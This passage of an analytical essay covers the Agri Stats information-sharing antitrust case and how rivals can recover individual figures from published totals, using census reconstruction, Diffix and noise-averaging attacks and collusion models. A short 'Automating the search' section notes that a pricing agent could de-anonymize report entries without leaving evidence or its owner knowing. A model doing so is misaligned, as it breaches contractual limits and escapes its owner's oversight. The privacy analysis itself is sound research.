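| Turkey | Reporting stopped | Down by up to 13.6% |
| Bacon | Reporting started | Up by more than 20% |
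| Bacon | Reporting stopped | Down by about 8.6% |

The estimates allow for other factors that affect prices, but they have weaknesses. "Up to" gives only the largest effect he found. Processors facing price-fixing lawsuits might have priced more cautiously even if the reports had continued. The pork and turkey reports also ended only months before the pandemic disrupted meat markets, so the comparison is sensitive to the choice of period and controls. The bacon result is more convincing because prices rose when the reports began and fell when they ended, though the fall was less than half as large as the rise.

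Even if the estimates are right, they measure the combined effect of everything Agri Stats supplied. Processors lost the averages, rankings, facility rows and consulting sessions at the same time, so we can't use the estimates to determine how much of the effect came from knowing individual competitors' figures.

### The company's defence

Agri Stats denied promoting industry-wide profits at the expense of competition. It said its mission was to make each subscriber more profitable by showing where that subscriber could be more efficient, and that it audited data partly to protect subscribers' confidentiality. Benchmarking can improve efficiency. For example, a plant manager who learns that other plants lose fewer birds or use less feed can try to match them without raising prices.

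Agri Stats tried and failed to end the government's case before trial. MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026) reports that Judge John Tunheim found in February that "numerous fact issues remain". The ruling meant that the dispute should go to trial, without deciding whether the government was right.

Private plaintiffs had mixed success against the industry. Perdue and Foster Farms defeated a price-fixing conspiracy claim by indirect turkey buyers earlier in 2026, according to *Turkey Buyers' Cost-Saving Deals Get OK In Price-Fix Fight* (Wood, 2026). That result covers only two processors, and it doesn't establish whether exchanging information exposed anyone or weakened competition.

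Most of the rest settled. In May, *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* (Neeley, 2026) described Agri Stats's settlements in the chicken, pork and turkey cases. An Illinois judge approved a group of turkey settlements in November, according to *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (PYMNTS, 2026). In August, chicken consumers asked a court to approve a settlement under which Agri Stats would remove competitor-specific prices and some rankings, according to *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026).

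### The terms of the judgment

The government and Agri Stats filed their proposed judgment on 7 May 2026 and a corrected version on 15 May. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) calls the judgment's terms the Justice Department's most detailed account so far of the line between lawful benchmarking and unlawful sharing. In some of the terms, "complex" means a single facility such as a hatchery, feed mill or processing plant.

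| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Sales reports | Agri Stats stops offering them |
| Participants | No names and no count of contributors |
| Rankings | None, but a contributor may learn which quartile it is in |
| Data from one contributor | Prohibited, with exceptions mainly for feed data |
| Averages and totals | At least three processors, none with more than 70 percent |
| Quartile averages | At least three complexes in each quartile |
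| Age of data | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days for production decisions |
| New price categories at EMI, a subsidiary | At least five processors, none with more than 50 percent of US sales |
| Access | Anyone in the United States may buy the reports, with limited exceptions |

Express Markets (EMI) publishes chicken prices by product. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, it may continue its current reports because they are "less detailed" and available to everyone. The conditions in the table apply only to categories it adds. For each new category, EMI must also show that at least three meat buyers asked for it or get the government's approval.

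The age rule combines an average with a minimum delay. Agri Stats can't report a month's data until the first day of the second month after it, so February's data comes out on 1 April at the earliest, when the newest item is 32 days old. Readers therefore can't use a long average to uncover last week's figures. The 90-day rule for production decisions is less effective for breeder chicks, because a reader still learns of a placement about three months before those birds start to lay, early enough to forecast a rise in output. But the reader now sees only totals or averages, not which company is expanding.

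### Seventy percent and the p-percent test

Requiring at least three processors and capping each one's share at 70 percent doesn't stop a processor from subtracting its own figure, as the earlier example of 60, 39 and 1 showed. If three processors have 70, 29 and 1 percent of a total of 100, the second can subtract its 29 and conclude that the largest has at most 71, which is only about 1.4 percent too high. A statistical office using the p-percent rule would withhold this total even with *p* set at only 5, because the second processor's estimate would have to be off by at least 3.5 units.

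The limits for new EMI categories leave a similar gap. Five processors with shares of 50, 49, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 percent meet the limits, yet the second can estimate the first one's sales to within 2 percent. EMI publishes prices, and those can be even easier to estimate. Suppose the largest processor charges $2.00 and the three small ones charge $2.20. If the second processor knows its own share of sales, it can remove its own price from the average and find that the other four charge about $2.004 on average, which is close to the largest processor's price.

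The wording leaves other gaps. The three-processor minimum and the 70 percent limit apply only to reports that cover at least half of US sales in the segment concerned. An average in a smaller report would apparently need only two contributors, and each could then work out the other's figure. The 70 percent limit also applies to a processor's share of the data in the whole report, so a processor with half of that data could still supply nearly all of one figure. Statement 6 was stricter on this point because it applied its cap to each published statistic.

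The quartile rule counts complexes, so one company may own several of the three. Suppose the three complexes with the lowest costs in a report have costs of 40, 42 and 47 cents per pound, and the published average is 43. A company that owns the first two can multiply the average by three, subtract its own costs, which total 82, and get 47 for its rival's complex. Agri Stats can tell the company which quartile its complexes are in. The company would also have to know that the quartile contains exactly three complexes, which the judgment bars Agri Stats from disclosing.

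Overlapping reports may also remain. Agri Stats sells general versions of its reports and special versions for groups of plants that share a trait, such as the size of the birds they process. The judgment lets customers buy both and has no rule requiring that reports be checked against each other. If a general and a special report differed by a single plant, readers could find that plant's figure by subtraction, as they found F's output from the totals of 120 and 100.

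### What withholding the names achieves

These calculations overstate the danger if the reader doesn't know who is in the report. The ban on participant lists and counts is therefore the main protection for the remaining averages, but it works better against some methods than others.

The ban works well against comparisons over time. A processor that can no longer ask whether Seaboard is in the January report can't easily tell whether a lower total means that Seaboard was absent or that everyone produced less. It also makes the difference between a general and a special report harder to use, because the reader has to know that the two reports differ by only one plant.

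It gives less protection in the 70, 29 and 1 example. The second processor's upper limit of 71 is valid regardless of who or how many the other contributors were. To treat 71 as an estimate, the processor need only know that one rival supplies almost all the rest. In a narrow product segment, its sales staff would probably know this from dealing with the same customers.

The reports may help readers rebuild the list of contributors. The judgment allows Agri Stats to state roughly what percentage of production a report covers, and the company has claimed that its chicken subscribers make up 98 percent of their market. If a report covers 98 percent of production, no processor with more than 2 percent can be missing from it entirely. Agri Stats may also continue to require processors to contribute data to receive the reports, so anyone who hears that a rival subscribes can conclude that its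 data is included.

Besides, subscribers received the old lists for years and won't forget them. The list of large competitors changes slowly because a new plant can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the complaint, the three largest pork companies have more than 60 percent of the market, and the ten largest have nearly 90 percent.

These concentrated industries still have several large companies, and no processor comes near 70 percent of a national total, so the loose limits matter mostly for narrow segments and special reports. For the broad averages, the judgment's terms provide protection in combination. It would be a mistake to borrow only the three-contributor minimum and the 70 percent cap, as others once borrowed the five-contributor minimum and the 25 percent cap.

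### Objections and approval

The advocacy group Economic Liberties condemned the settlement in May. It objected that companies could evade the terms by posting sensitive information publicly, and that Agri Stats's consultants could keep meeting with competing processors, with only an unenforceable promise not to advise on prices. It also claimed that Agri Stats could keep issuing sales reports.

The last claim conflicts with the judgment printed in the Federal Register, which orders Agri Stats to stop offering its sales books. The claim has some basis because the judgment allows two exceptions. EMI's price reports continue, and Agri Stats may still use sales data to calculate figures in its report on operating profits. The promise about consultants is part of the judgment, so the government could ask the court to hold the company in contempt for breaking it. A breach would be harder to detect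 if the advice were spoken in a private meeting, though a court-appointed monitor will oversee the company for up to seven years.

Opening the reports to everyone lets grocery chains and restaurants negotiate with the same averages as the processors, which addresses an imbalance the government considered central. But each new reader also brings outside data that could help identify contributors, and a large buyer already holds invoices from many of them. The judgment allows Agri Stats to prohibit its customers from de-anonymizing its reports.

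On 11 September, four months after the settlement became public, Clough (2026) reported in *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* that the Minnesota court had granted final approval. The judgment runs for ten years, or seven if the government decides it is no longer needed. Agri Stats also agreed to pay the states $350,000, according to the stipulation posted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

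### Public figures, capacity and customers

Outside data can also help narrow down one contributor's output when a report gives only a true total, with no unnamed rows to match. Suppose A to E produce 100 units in total. B, which produces 22, sees that total and wants to know A's output, which is 24. B knows from the 25 percent cap that A produced at most 25 units, but it has no useful lower limit.

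B can find one from public information about the other three agents:

1. E publishes its accounts, which put its output at 16 units. A, C and D must have produced the other 62.
2. C's plant can make at most 21 units and D's at most 19. A therefore produced at least 22, and B's range for A is 22 to 25.
3. A customer that buys everything C makes mentions that it received 20 units. That leaves 42 for A and D. D made at most 19, so A made at least 23.

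B now knows that A produced between 23 and 25 units. A actually produced 24, the midpoint, though B can't be sure of that. The operator could not have detected any of these steps from the total.

Companies disclose some of this information themselves. The former chief executive of the chicken company Sanderson Farms told investors during calls in 2009 and later that he had no plans to expand, and described the bird weights he saw in Agri Stats's figures for different parts of the market. A competitor who hears a contributor's plans can roughly estimate that contributor's output and subtract it from the total.

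Public price data was of limited use in this case. The US Department of Agriculture's reports were less detailed than Agri Stats's, and chicken and turkey companies supplied data for them voluntarily. A reader could use the department's reports to check an estimate for a broad category but not for one kind of packaged drumstick.

Customers are a better source because they know exactly what they paid and to whom. In 2016, an Agri Stats account manager allegedly told Cargill how its ground turkey prices compared with those of other suppliers at three named grocery chains. At one chain, Cargill's price was 24 cents higher than that of "other supplier". The message didn't name that supplier, but Cargill's sales staff could probably have identified it by asking the buyer or looking at the shelves. Agri Stats referred readers to such documents for their contents and denied the plaintiffs' description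 of them.

### Automating the search

The events in the complaint took place before companies had capable language models. Tyson used several employees and regular meetings to identify its competitors' pork plants in the reports, and Mountaire made similar work part of someone's job, but only some of that work needs people today.

A spreadsheet can find the same four-decimal number in two books. Recognizing the first plant is harder because it requires knowing who makes what and where. Much of that information appears in permits, trade magazines, company filings and job advertisements. A language model with a search tool could read these for every plant in a segment and compare them with every row in a report, which most analysts would find too tedious. It could also collect the accounts and plant capacities that B used above.

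There is little direct evidence on company data, but the attack on a copy of Clio offers a rough comparison from a different field. When a language model guessed patients' diseases without the system's output, its background knowledge led to some correct guesses but many more wrong ones. A meat plant with a unique product may be much easier to recognize than a patient with a common symptom, while two ordinary plants may be impossible to tell apart.

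Wrong guesses harm the company reading the report. If it mistakes one rival's expansion for another's, it may retaliate against the wrong one. Language models can produce a plausible name for every row, even rows with no identifying feature, so a careful reader would accept a name only if independent figures agreed with it.

Automation also makes a contractual ban on identification harder to enforce. The plaintiffs could point to Tyson's meetings, a Mountaire employee's duties and a Cargill spreadsheet. A pricing agent that links the entries to companies while setting prices may leave no such evidence, and its owner may not know it did so.

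## Rounded and lightly randomized statistics

Coarser figures would have made it harder for Tyson's analyst to match rows across Agri Stats's books. An operator can make totals less precise too, by rounding them or adding a small random error to each, while still applying the two caps.

### Rounding to the nearest 10

Suppose all agents produce whole units and the operator rounds every total to the nearest 10, with halves going up. The published totals are still 100 for agents A to E and 120 for A to F, but a reader can now infer only that the first group produced 95 to 104 units and the second 115 to 124. F therefore produced between 11 and 29 units, and the reader can't tell that the exact figure is 20.

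This protects F, but the protection weakens as the operator publishes more overlapping totals. Suppose two small agents, G and H, produce 5 and 4 units, and the reader knows both figures, perhaps from having planted the agents. The operator also publishes each original group's total with G added and again with H added. All six totals pass both caps.

| Group | True total (hidden) | Published total | What the reader can conclude |
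|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 100 | 100 | A to E produced 95 to 104 |
| A to F | 120 | 120 | A to F produced 115 to 124 |
| A to E, and G | 105 | 110 | A to E produced at least 100 |
| A to F, and G | 125 | 130 | A to F produced at least 120 |
| A to E, and H | 104 | 100 | A to E produced at most 100 |
| A to F, and H | 124 | 120 | A to F produced at most 120 |

The totals that include G narrow F's output to between 16 and 24 units. The totals that include H then reveal both groups' exact output, which puts F's at 20. A reader who controls G can get the same result without H by changing G's entry one unit at a time. The published total for A to E and G is 100 when G reports 4 units and 110 when it reports 5, so A to E must have produced exactly 100.

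A reader who doesn't know any agent's output can instead average the increase in the rounded total across many groups when D is added. D produced 18 units. If the groups' totals without D end in every digit equally often, adding D raises the rounded total by 20 in four cases out of five and by 10 in the fifth, so the average increase is 18, which is D's output.

Rounding also adds little error to an insider's guess from the average. With the exact total of 100, A guesses 19 units for each of its four rivals. With the rounded total, A knows that they produced between 71 and 80 units together, or 17.75 to 20 each on average. That uncertainty is smaller than the guess's typical error of 2 units even with the exact total.

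### The Dinur–Nissim theorem

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, proved a general limit on what small errors can hide. In their setting, a database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, each either 0 or 1. A reader names a group *S* and receives an answer *a*(*S*), which differs from the group's true count by at most *E*:

|*a*(*S*) − Σ *d*ᵢ| ≤ *E*, where the sum runs over everyone in *S*

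If *E* is much smaller than √*n*, a reader who asks about somewhat more than *n* random groups can rebuild nearly the whole database, and an ordinary computer can do the calculation in a reasonable time. In a database of 10,000 people, √*n* is 100 and a random group has about 5,000 members. Such a group easily meets a minimum of five. It also meets the share cap unless hardly anyone has a 1.

The proof is simplest when the reader can ask about every possible group. The reader looks for any candidate database that agrees with all the answers to within *E*. At least one exists, because the true database meets this condition. For the group of people whom the candidate lists as 0 but who are really 1, the candidate's count is zero and the true count is the size of the group. Both counts must be within *E* of the published answer, so the group has at most 2*E* members. By the same argument, at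 most 2*E* people are listed as 1 but are really 0, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4*E* people.

Asking about every group would take 2ⁿ questions, so the practical version uses random groups. Suppose a candidate is wrong about *m* people. A random group includes about half of them, some listed too high and others too low. Even if the mistakes balance overall, they rarely cancel within one group, and the candidate's count typically misses the true count by about √*m*/2. In the database of 10,000, a candidate that is wrong about 100 people typically misses by about 5. If no published answer is off by more than 2, a miss of 5 contradicts the published answer and rules the candidate out.

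A bad candidate may fit the answer to one question, but the chance that it fits the answers to thousands is negligible. The reader can use linear programming to find a set of values that fits the answers, then round each value to 0 or 1, without testing candidates one by one.

The theorem describes what happens as *n* grows, so it can't be used to draw conclusions about a total with five contributors. If answers are off by at most 1, the bound of 4*E* allows a candidate to be wrong about four of the five people. The theorem also requires many permissible groups, and a minimum of five leaves only one in a database of five. Finally, it applies to bits rather than outputs, and an error that hides a bit may be far too small to hide the difference between 16 units and 24.

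It does apply to a log with thousands of agents whose readers can choose their own groups. Such a log can satisfy both caps and add a small error to every answer, yet still expose nearly everyone. The reasoning works at any size because each further answer rules out some of the remaining possibilities. The rounded totals with G and H ruled out possibilities for F with only six published numbers.

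### Noise that depends on the contributors

Diffix, which blocks queries about very small groups, also adds noise to its answers. Aircloak, the company that sold it, promised unlimited queries and less noise than under differential privacy, a formal limit on how much one person's data can affect what is published.

When a user asks how many people meet a list of conditions, Diffix adds two random numbers to the count for each condition in the list, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first depends on the wording of the condition, and the second also depends on which people meet the whole list. With three conditions, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 2.4 people. Diffix adds the same numbers each time a user asks the same question, so the user can't average the noise away. Its designers called this "sticky" noise.

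Gadotti and colleagues found that the noise itself gives people away. Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 27-year-old man from his postcode in the database, and wants to know whether he has a certain illness. The attacker asks for two counts:

- men in that postcode without the illness;
- men in that postcode without the illness who are not 27.

If Bob has the illness, he belongs to neither group, so the two groups contain the same people. Most of the noise is then identical and disappears when the attacker subtracts one count from the other, leaving noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. If Bob is healthy, he belongs only to the first group, so the groups differ. Diffix then draws new noise for every condition, and the standard deviation of the difference doubles to 2.8. The attacker can therefore learn about Bob from how widely the differences vary, as well as from their average.

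One pair of counts isn't enough to measure this, so the attacker repeats the comparison, leaving out a different attribute each time. With five known attributes, this worked 89.4 percent of the time on synthetic data chosen to suit the attack. A second attack adds conditions that everyone in the group already meets, which makes Diffix draw new noise. The difference between the two counts then keeps changing if Bob is in one of the groups, and stays the same if he is in neither.

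Gadotti and colleagues ran the second attack on four real datasets. It inferred a private attribute for at least 93 percent of the people in them, with an accuracy between 93.3 and 97.1 percent and a median of 304 queries per person. A limit on queries would not have stopped the attack, because a version that used at most 32 queries per person still targeted 55.4 percent of people and was right 91.7 percent of the time.

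Aircloak had claimed that the French data protection authority considered Diffix's output anonymous under European law. Gadotti and colleagues concluded that Diffix alone did not meet the European guidance, which requires protection against inferring a person's attributes. They suggested combining such systems with other safeguards, including query audits. Diffix's developers later released a simpler version, Diffix Elm, that supports fewer query types.

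A log's operator could make the same mistake. Suppose it adds a random error to each total and reuses that error whenever the same agents contribute. F is the only agent in the south. To find out whether F sells frozen goods, a reader requests the total for all agents selling frozen goods and the total for those outside the south. If the two answers are identical, the reader can infer, without recovering any output, that F almost certainly doesn't sell them.

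### Averaging out bounded noise

TableBuilder, an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, lets users make their own tables from census data. The tool adds a random whole number from a fixed range to each count, returns zero for small counts, and reuses the same random number whenever a query covers the same people. Asghar and Kaafar (2019) showed how to remove this noise in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*.

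Their attack estimates the same count many times by adding answers about different groups of people. For example, the population of a suburb equals the number of residents under 30 plus the number aged 30 and over, and also the number under 40 plus the number aged 40 and over. Each answer has its own error, so the average over many splits approaches the true population.

When the errors ranged from −2 to 2, Asghar and Kaafar recovered the counts for every value of an attribute with more than 100 values, using 400 queries per value. They also recovered small counts that the algorithm had replaced with zero. Keeping the range of the errors secret would not help much, because they could work out a range of −5 to 5 with 200 queries and a success rate above 95 percent.

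For ethical reasons, they used synthetic data and a programming interface to the algorithm instead of the live census tool. The result shows that the protection method is weak, but not that anyone has extracted real census answers this way. They would prefer to fix the weakness by adding more noise as the number of queries grows.

The five-contributor minimum gives a small log some protection because it limits how readers can split a group. Six agents, for example, can't be split into two groups that both meet the minimum. But ten agents can be split into two fives in 126 ways, and eleven into a five and a six in 462 ways. Suppose the eleven agents are similar enough in size for every group to pass the share cap, and the operator adds an error between −2 and 2 to each total. A reader who requests all 924 groups can average the splits to estimate the total for all eleven agents and the total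 for any ten. The difference between these estimates gives the remaining agent's output, with a typical error of about 0.15 units. If outputs are whole numbers, rounding this result almost always gives the exact figure.

An operator who publishes only a few fixed totals avoids this attack. The same small error then gives some protection, because readers have too few answers to average.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

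The US Census Bureau carried out the best-known reconstruction from real published statistics in an attack on its own tables. It had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many for single census blocks, which can be as small as one household or even one person. Before making the tables, the bureau had lightly randomized the data by swapping some households with others elsewhere.

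*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, by Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), describes the experiment. Several of them, including Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, had worked on it at the bureau. The researchers treated each count published in 34 sets of tables as an equation about the people in a block. They then used software to search for a list of people, each with a sex, age, race and ethnicity, that matched every count.

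In one block in South Dakota, the tables show a single resident who is white, male, not Hispanic and between 25 and 29 years old. A reader can assemble his record by combining the tables. A block in Alabama had 16 residents, four white and twelve Black, and only one list of residents matches its tables by sex, age and race.

Abowd and colleagues also calculated how much two lists could differ while still matching the tables. With ages sorted into 38 groups, only one list was possible in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An outsider can do this calculation from the published tables alone and so knows which blocks have been rebuilt exactly. Nationwide, at most about a fifth of the records could differ.

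These exact records agree with the bureau's file after swapping, so they do not always match what residents reported. The swapped file matched the original responses for 96 percent of people overall, but for only 74 percent in blocks with fewer than ten residents.

Rebuilt records have no names, so to identify the people in them, an attacker needs another source that lists names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. Abowd and colleagues used two. The first combined data that the bureau had bought from four commercial providers around 2010. The second took the same details from the census responses, to represent an attacker with nearly perfect information. They linked each source to the rebuilt records by block, sex and age, then checked whether the race and ethnicity on the linked record matched what that person had reported.

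With the commercial data, they linked 166 million people, and 68 million of those links (41 percent) were correct. Using the census's own details raised this to 209 million correct links out of 268 million, or 78 percent. The blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that the bureau's earlier worst case was about 180 million correct matches, or 58 percent of the population, and that Abowd called those results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

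### Whether guessing works as well

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Census Bureau had never compared its results with guesses. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes, ages and sexes, and found that a random combination of age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6 percent of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block is right for 77.8 percent of people. Together, the two guesses would match someone in the block on all four traits 40.9 percent of the time.

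At that point, the bureau had reported that 46.48 percent of its rebuilt records matched a real person on the same traits. Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that the method did little better than a random number generator. They also noted that the match rate was about three times higher in large blocks than in small ones. Reconstruction ought to work best in small blocks, whereas a random combination of traits is more likely to match someone in a large one.

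The 46 percent is a poor measure of what the tables reveal, mainly because a record counts as correct only if the exact age matches. Most block tables give ages in groups, so the software often had to pick an age within the right group. When Abowd and colleagues accept any age in that group, agreement with the original responses rises from 47 to 92 percent. Ruggles and Van Riper agree that someone can rearrange the key table into individual records with near-perfect accuracy, apart from exact ages. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether records can be rebuilt than about whether rebuilding them harms anyone.

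Abowd and colleagues also object to how the simulation counted matches. Their method matches each real person at most once, while the simulation could match many random combinations to the same person. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't meet the demand for a comparison with guessing. They later made that comparison, using two simple rules for guessing a person's race and ethnicity. One always picks the most common combination in the block, and the other picks a combination at random, weighted by its share of the block's population.

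| Share of linked people whose race and ethnicity were right | With commercial data | With the census's own details |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Everyone: most common combination | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Everyone: proportional guess | 39.9% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed group: reconstruction | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most exposed group: most common combination | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Most exposed group: proportional guess | 20.9% | 20.2% |

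Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the population as a whole. With the commercial data, always guessing the most common combination even beats the reconstruction. But the reconstruction does better for the group labelled "most exposed" in the table. Each person in this group differs from most of their block in race or ethnicity, lives in a block with only one possible list, and is the only person there of their sex and age group. Guessing fails for them because they are unlike their neighbours, while the reconstruction is right about 19 times in 20.

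Abowd and colleagues argue that only the second result is a breach of confidentiality. Statistics breach confidentiality when they reveal something a reader could not have inferred without the person's response. If 96.7 percent of a county's residents are white, anyone can guess that a particular resident is white, even if that person never answered the census. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes a similar point from the critics' side and calls guessing the majority race a "simple inference non-attack".

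The 95 percent figure needs two qualifications. The most exposed group has about 3.4 million people, roughly 1 percent of the population, and even with the census's own details the attack linked only 2.4 million of them. The commercial figure covers only people whom the commercial data placed in the right block. Only 37 percent of all the commercial records matched a census response on person, block, sex and age group, and an attacker would not know which ones. A real attacker with that data would therefore be wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

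Other critics questioned whether an attacker could trust the rebuilt records. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each assigns identities differently. Ruggles wrote that an investigator would give up after realizing that most of the rebuilt data were wrong. The calculation of how much the reconstructions can differ is a strong reply to both, at least for the 97 million people in blocks where only one reconstruction fits the tables. An attacker would still face uncertainty from swapping and from errors in their list of names.

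### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

By July 2025, the *Harvard Data Science Review* had accepted a version of the bureau's paper that includes the comparison with guessing. This answered the main methodological complaint but did not end the argument. The history *It's None of Their Damn Business* maintains that nobody outside the bureau has been documented revealing an identified person's responses from the decennial census. The bureau's experiment doesn't contradict this, since its own staff ran it and checked the results against confidential responses. The review *Anonymization* found no other documented case of this kind of reconstruction succeeding on real summary statistics that a publisher had chosen in advance.

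The dispute moved from journals to government policy in June 2026, when the Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to its statistics, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The bureau may now publish less detailed figures or withhold them. A department spokesperson said indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its products. Abowd warned that the bureau would have to completely redesign its plans for the 2030 redistricting data.

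Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that the department issued the order without public or expert input, after conservative groups campaigned against the methods. *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, from the same outlet, reports that bureau officials conceded in August that the ban would prevent them from publishing some data. The order returns the bureau to withholding and merging figures, which is the approach behind the two caps. That approach has the same weakness against overlapping totals, and the order is not evidence that the old tables were safe.

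The census experiment supports the claim that a large set of detailed, overlapping statistics can amount to publishing the records, even after light swapping. People sometimes cite it as proof that anonymized statistics in general are known to fail, which is a broader claim than it supports. Neither side's evidence shows that outsiders could name most people in the 2010 data. The experiment also did not test the two caps. Its tables covered blocks with as few as one resident, which a minimum of five would have excluded.

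The census tables held about 5 billion independent counts for inhabited areas, or roughly 16 for each person in the country. A log that gives a single total for five agents has far too little data for this kind of reconstruction. However, the earlier example exposed all six agents with only one exact total per agent. Matching names to the results is also much easier in a log, because a seller in a small market usually knows all its rivals already, whereas an attacker on the census needs an accurate list of names and addresses for millions of people.

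## How accurate a recovered figure must be to help agents police one another

Sellers who tacitly hold output down need to notice when one of them produces more, and it helps to know which one. A published total gives only a weak signal of the increase and doesn't show who made it. A recovered figure can show both if it is accurate enough, and the accuracy needed depends on the size of the increase the sellers want to catch.

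### One agent adds five units

Suppose A to E have an unspoken understanding to stay at their usual outputs, which add up to 100 units. Swings in demand move all five up and down together, so the total varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 5 units. One week, when demand is average, C raises its output from 20 units to 25, which brings the total to 105. Demand alone pushes the total to 105 or higher in about 16 percent of weeks, or about eight times a year, so the others have little reason to suspect anyone. Even if they did suspect that someone had raised output, they could not identify C from the total.

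Now suppose they can recover each agent's output with an error of 2.2 units, the same error a stranger has when estimating the output of an agent that joins or leaves the log. C's figure is 5 units above its usual level, or 2.3 times the error. Chance alone produces a gap that large for any one agent in about 1 percent of weeks.

An uncertainty of 2.2 units is possible here with overlapping totals for the same week, but not with totals for successive weeks, because their difference would include the whole swing in demand. If the operator rounds each overlapping total to the nearest 5, subtracting one from the other gives C's output with an error of about 2 units. C's own share of the swing in demand, about 1 unit, brings the uncertainty to 2.2.

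Agents that retaliate too readily will start conflicts without cause. Suppose they choose an alarm level that chance alone would reach about once a year. If they watch five recovered figures, they have to set a stricter level for each one to keep that rate, but they still catch C more often than they would by watching the total.

| | Published total | Recovered figures for all five agents |
|---|---|---|
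| Typical variation when nobody departs | 5 units | 2.2 units each |
| Alarm level | 10.4 units above normal | 5.9 units above normal |
| Chance of catching C in the first week | 14% | 35% |
| Identifies C | No | Yes |

If C keeps producing 25 units, the others can average the totals over several weeks. About five weeks of totals give them evidence as strong as one week's recovered figure, provided demand swings are independent from week to week. However long they waited, they could not tell a lasting rise in demand from C's increase.

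An insider can again use its own sales to allow for the swing in demand. If demand moved every agent's output by exactly the same percentage, B would notice the 5 extra units in the total but couldn't tell which of A, C, D or E had produced them.

As a rough guide, the error has to be less than half the departure the agents want to catch. An error of 2.2 units is small enough to detect an increase of 5 but not an increase of 2, which requires an error below 1.

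A small error is not enough, however. A's guess from the average was 19 units for each rival, which was off by only about 2 units. But when C adds 5 units, the guess rises to 20.25 for all four rivals, so it doesn't single out C. The regression on attendance doesn't help either, because one week's increase barely changes the long-run averages it estimates.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) shows how sellers can sustain collusion when they see only a noisy public figure. In the model, several firms make the same product. Each chooses its output without seeing the others', and all see the market price, which depends on total output and on random demand that no firm observes.

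The firms hold output down as long as the price stays at or above a trigger price. When the price falls below the trigger, they all raise output to the level they would choose if they were not coordinating. They keep it there for a fixed time and then return to the lower level.

To see why this can deter cheating, let *g*(*r*) be a firm's expected profit in a normal period if it produces *r* units and the others keep to the understanding. Let *d* be its expected profit in a period of price war, and *q*(*r*) the chance that the price falls below the trigger. The discount factor β is the value today of one dollar of next period's profit, and the firms return to normal *T* periods after the price drop. The firm's long-run value is

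*V*(*r*) = *d*/(1 − β) + (*g*(*r*) − *d*)/(1 − β + (β − β^*T*) · *q*(*r*))

The first term is what the firm would earn in a permanent price war, and the second is what it gains from the understanding. Producing more raises *g*(*r*), but it also lowers the price, which raises *q*(*r*) in the denominator. The understanding holds if the agreed output gives each firm the highest *V*. At that output, a firm's immediate gain from producing slightly more would equal its loss from the added risk of a price war.

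No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war begins because demand happened to be low. The firms know this but still start price wars, because if they ignored low prices, each could cheat without risk and would do so.

These wars can be expensive. Green and Porter describe an industry whose trade association circulates weekly prices. Each normal week has a 2.5 percent chance of a price below the trigger, and each war lasts ten weeks. The industry therefore has about one war a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars. They chose these numbers to approximate Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

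Recovered figures could spare the firms most of this. If A, B, D and E can see that nobody raised output, they have no reason to respond to a bad week. The model requires that firms lack accurate, current data on market shares.

Knowing who cheated is less useful when firms cannot punish the cheater alone. The firms in Green and Porter's model sell one product at one price and can change only their output, so if they flooded the market to punish C, they would also hurt A, B, D and E.

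Knowing which firm defected helps the others when they can target it. Sappington and Turner (2022), in *Information Sharing and Collusion*, collect several ways to do this from the economics literature. Rivals can flood the defector's main region, offer discounts to its main customers, stop sharing planning information with it, or encourage its suppliers to withhold essential inputs. Sappington and Turner argue that totals protect consumers partly because a firm is more willing to defect when the others can't single it out. They add that totals can still help a cartel, for example by showing whether its members made a promised cut in joint output.

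The plaintiffs in the pork litigation against Agri Stats and its subscribers made the stronger claim that processors used the reports to "police each other's production figures" for signs of cheating, according to Donna and Walsh (2022) in *(Lack of) Competition, Coordination, and Information Sharing in the Pork Industry*. Estimates of Agri Stats' effect on prices don't test this allegation.

### Cartels that hid their own figures

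Some cartels could have shared individual figures but chose to share only totals. At meetings in Italy, makers of isostatic graphite, a material for electrodes and semiconductors, passed around a calculator into which each entered its sales, so that everyone saw only the sum. European makers of copper plumbing tubes at first reported their sales firm by firm for a shared spreadsheet. From 1998 they sent their figures to a statistical bureau that returned only totals, so each firm could calculate its own market share but not the others'.

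Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, note that these cartels were clearly illegal, so a wish to comply with antitrust law can't easily explain the secrecy. They explain it by arguing that information about rivals helps members catch cheats and adjust prices to demand, but also helps a member who is thinking of cheating to choose the best time and place.

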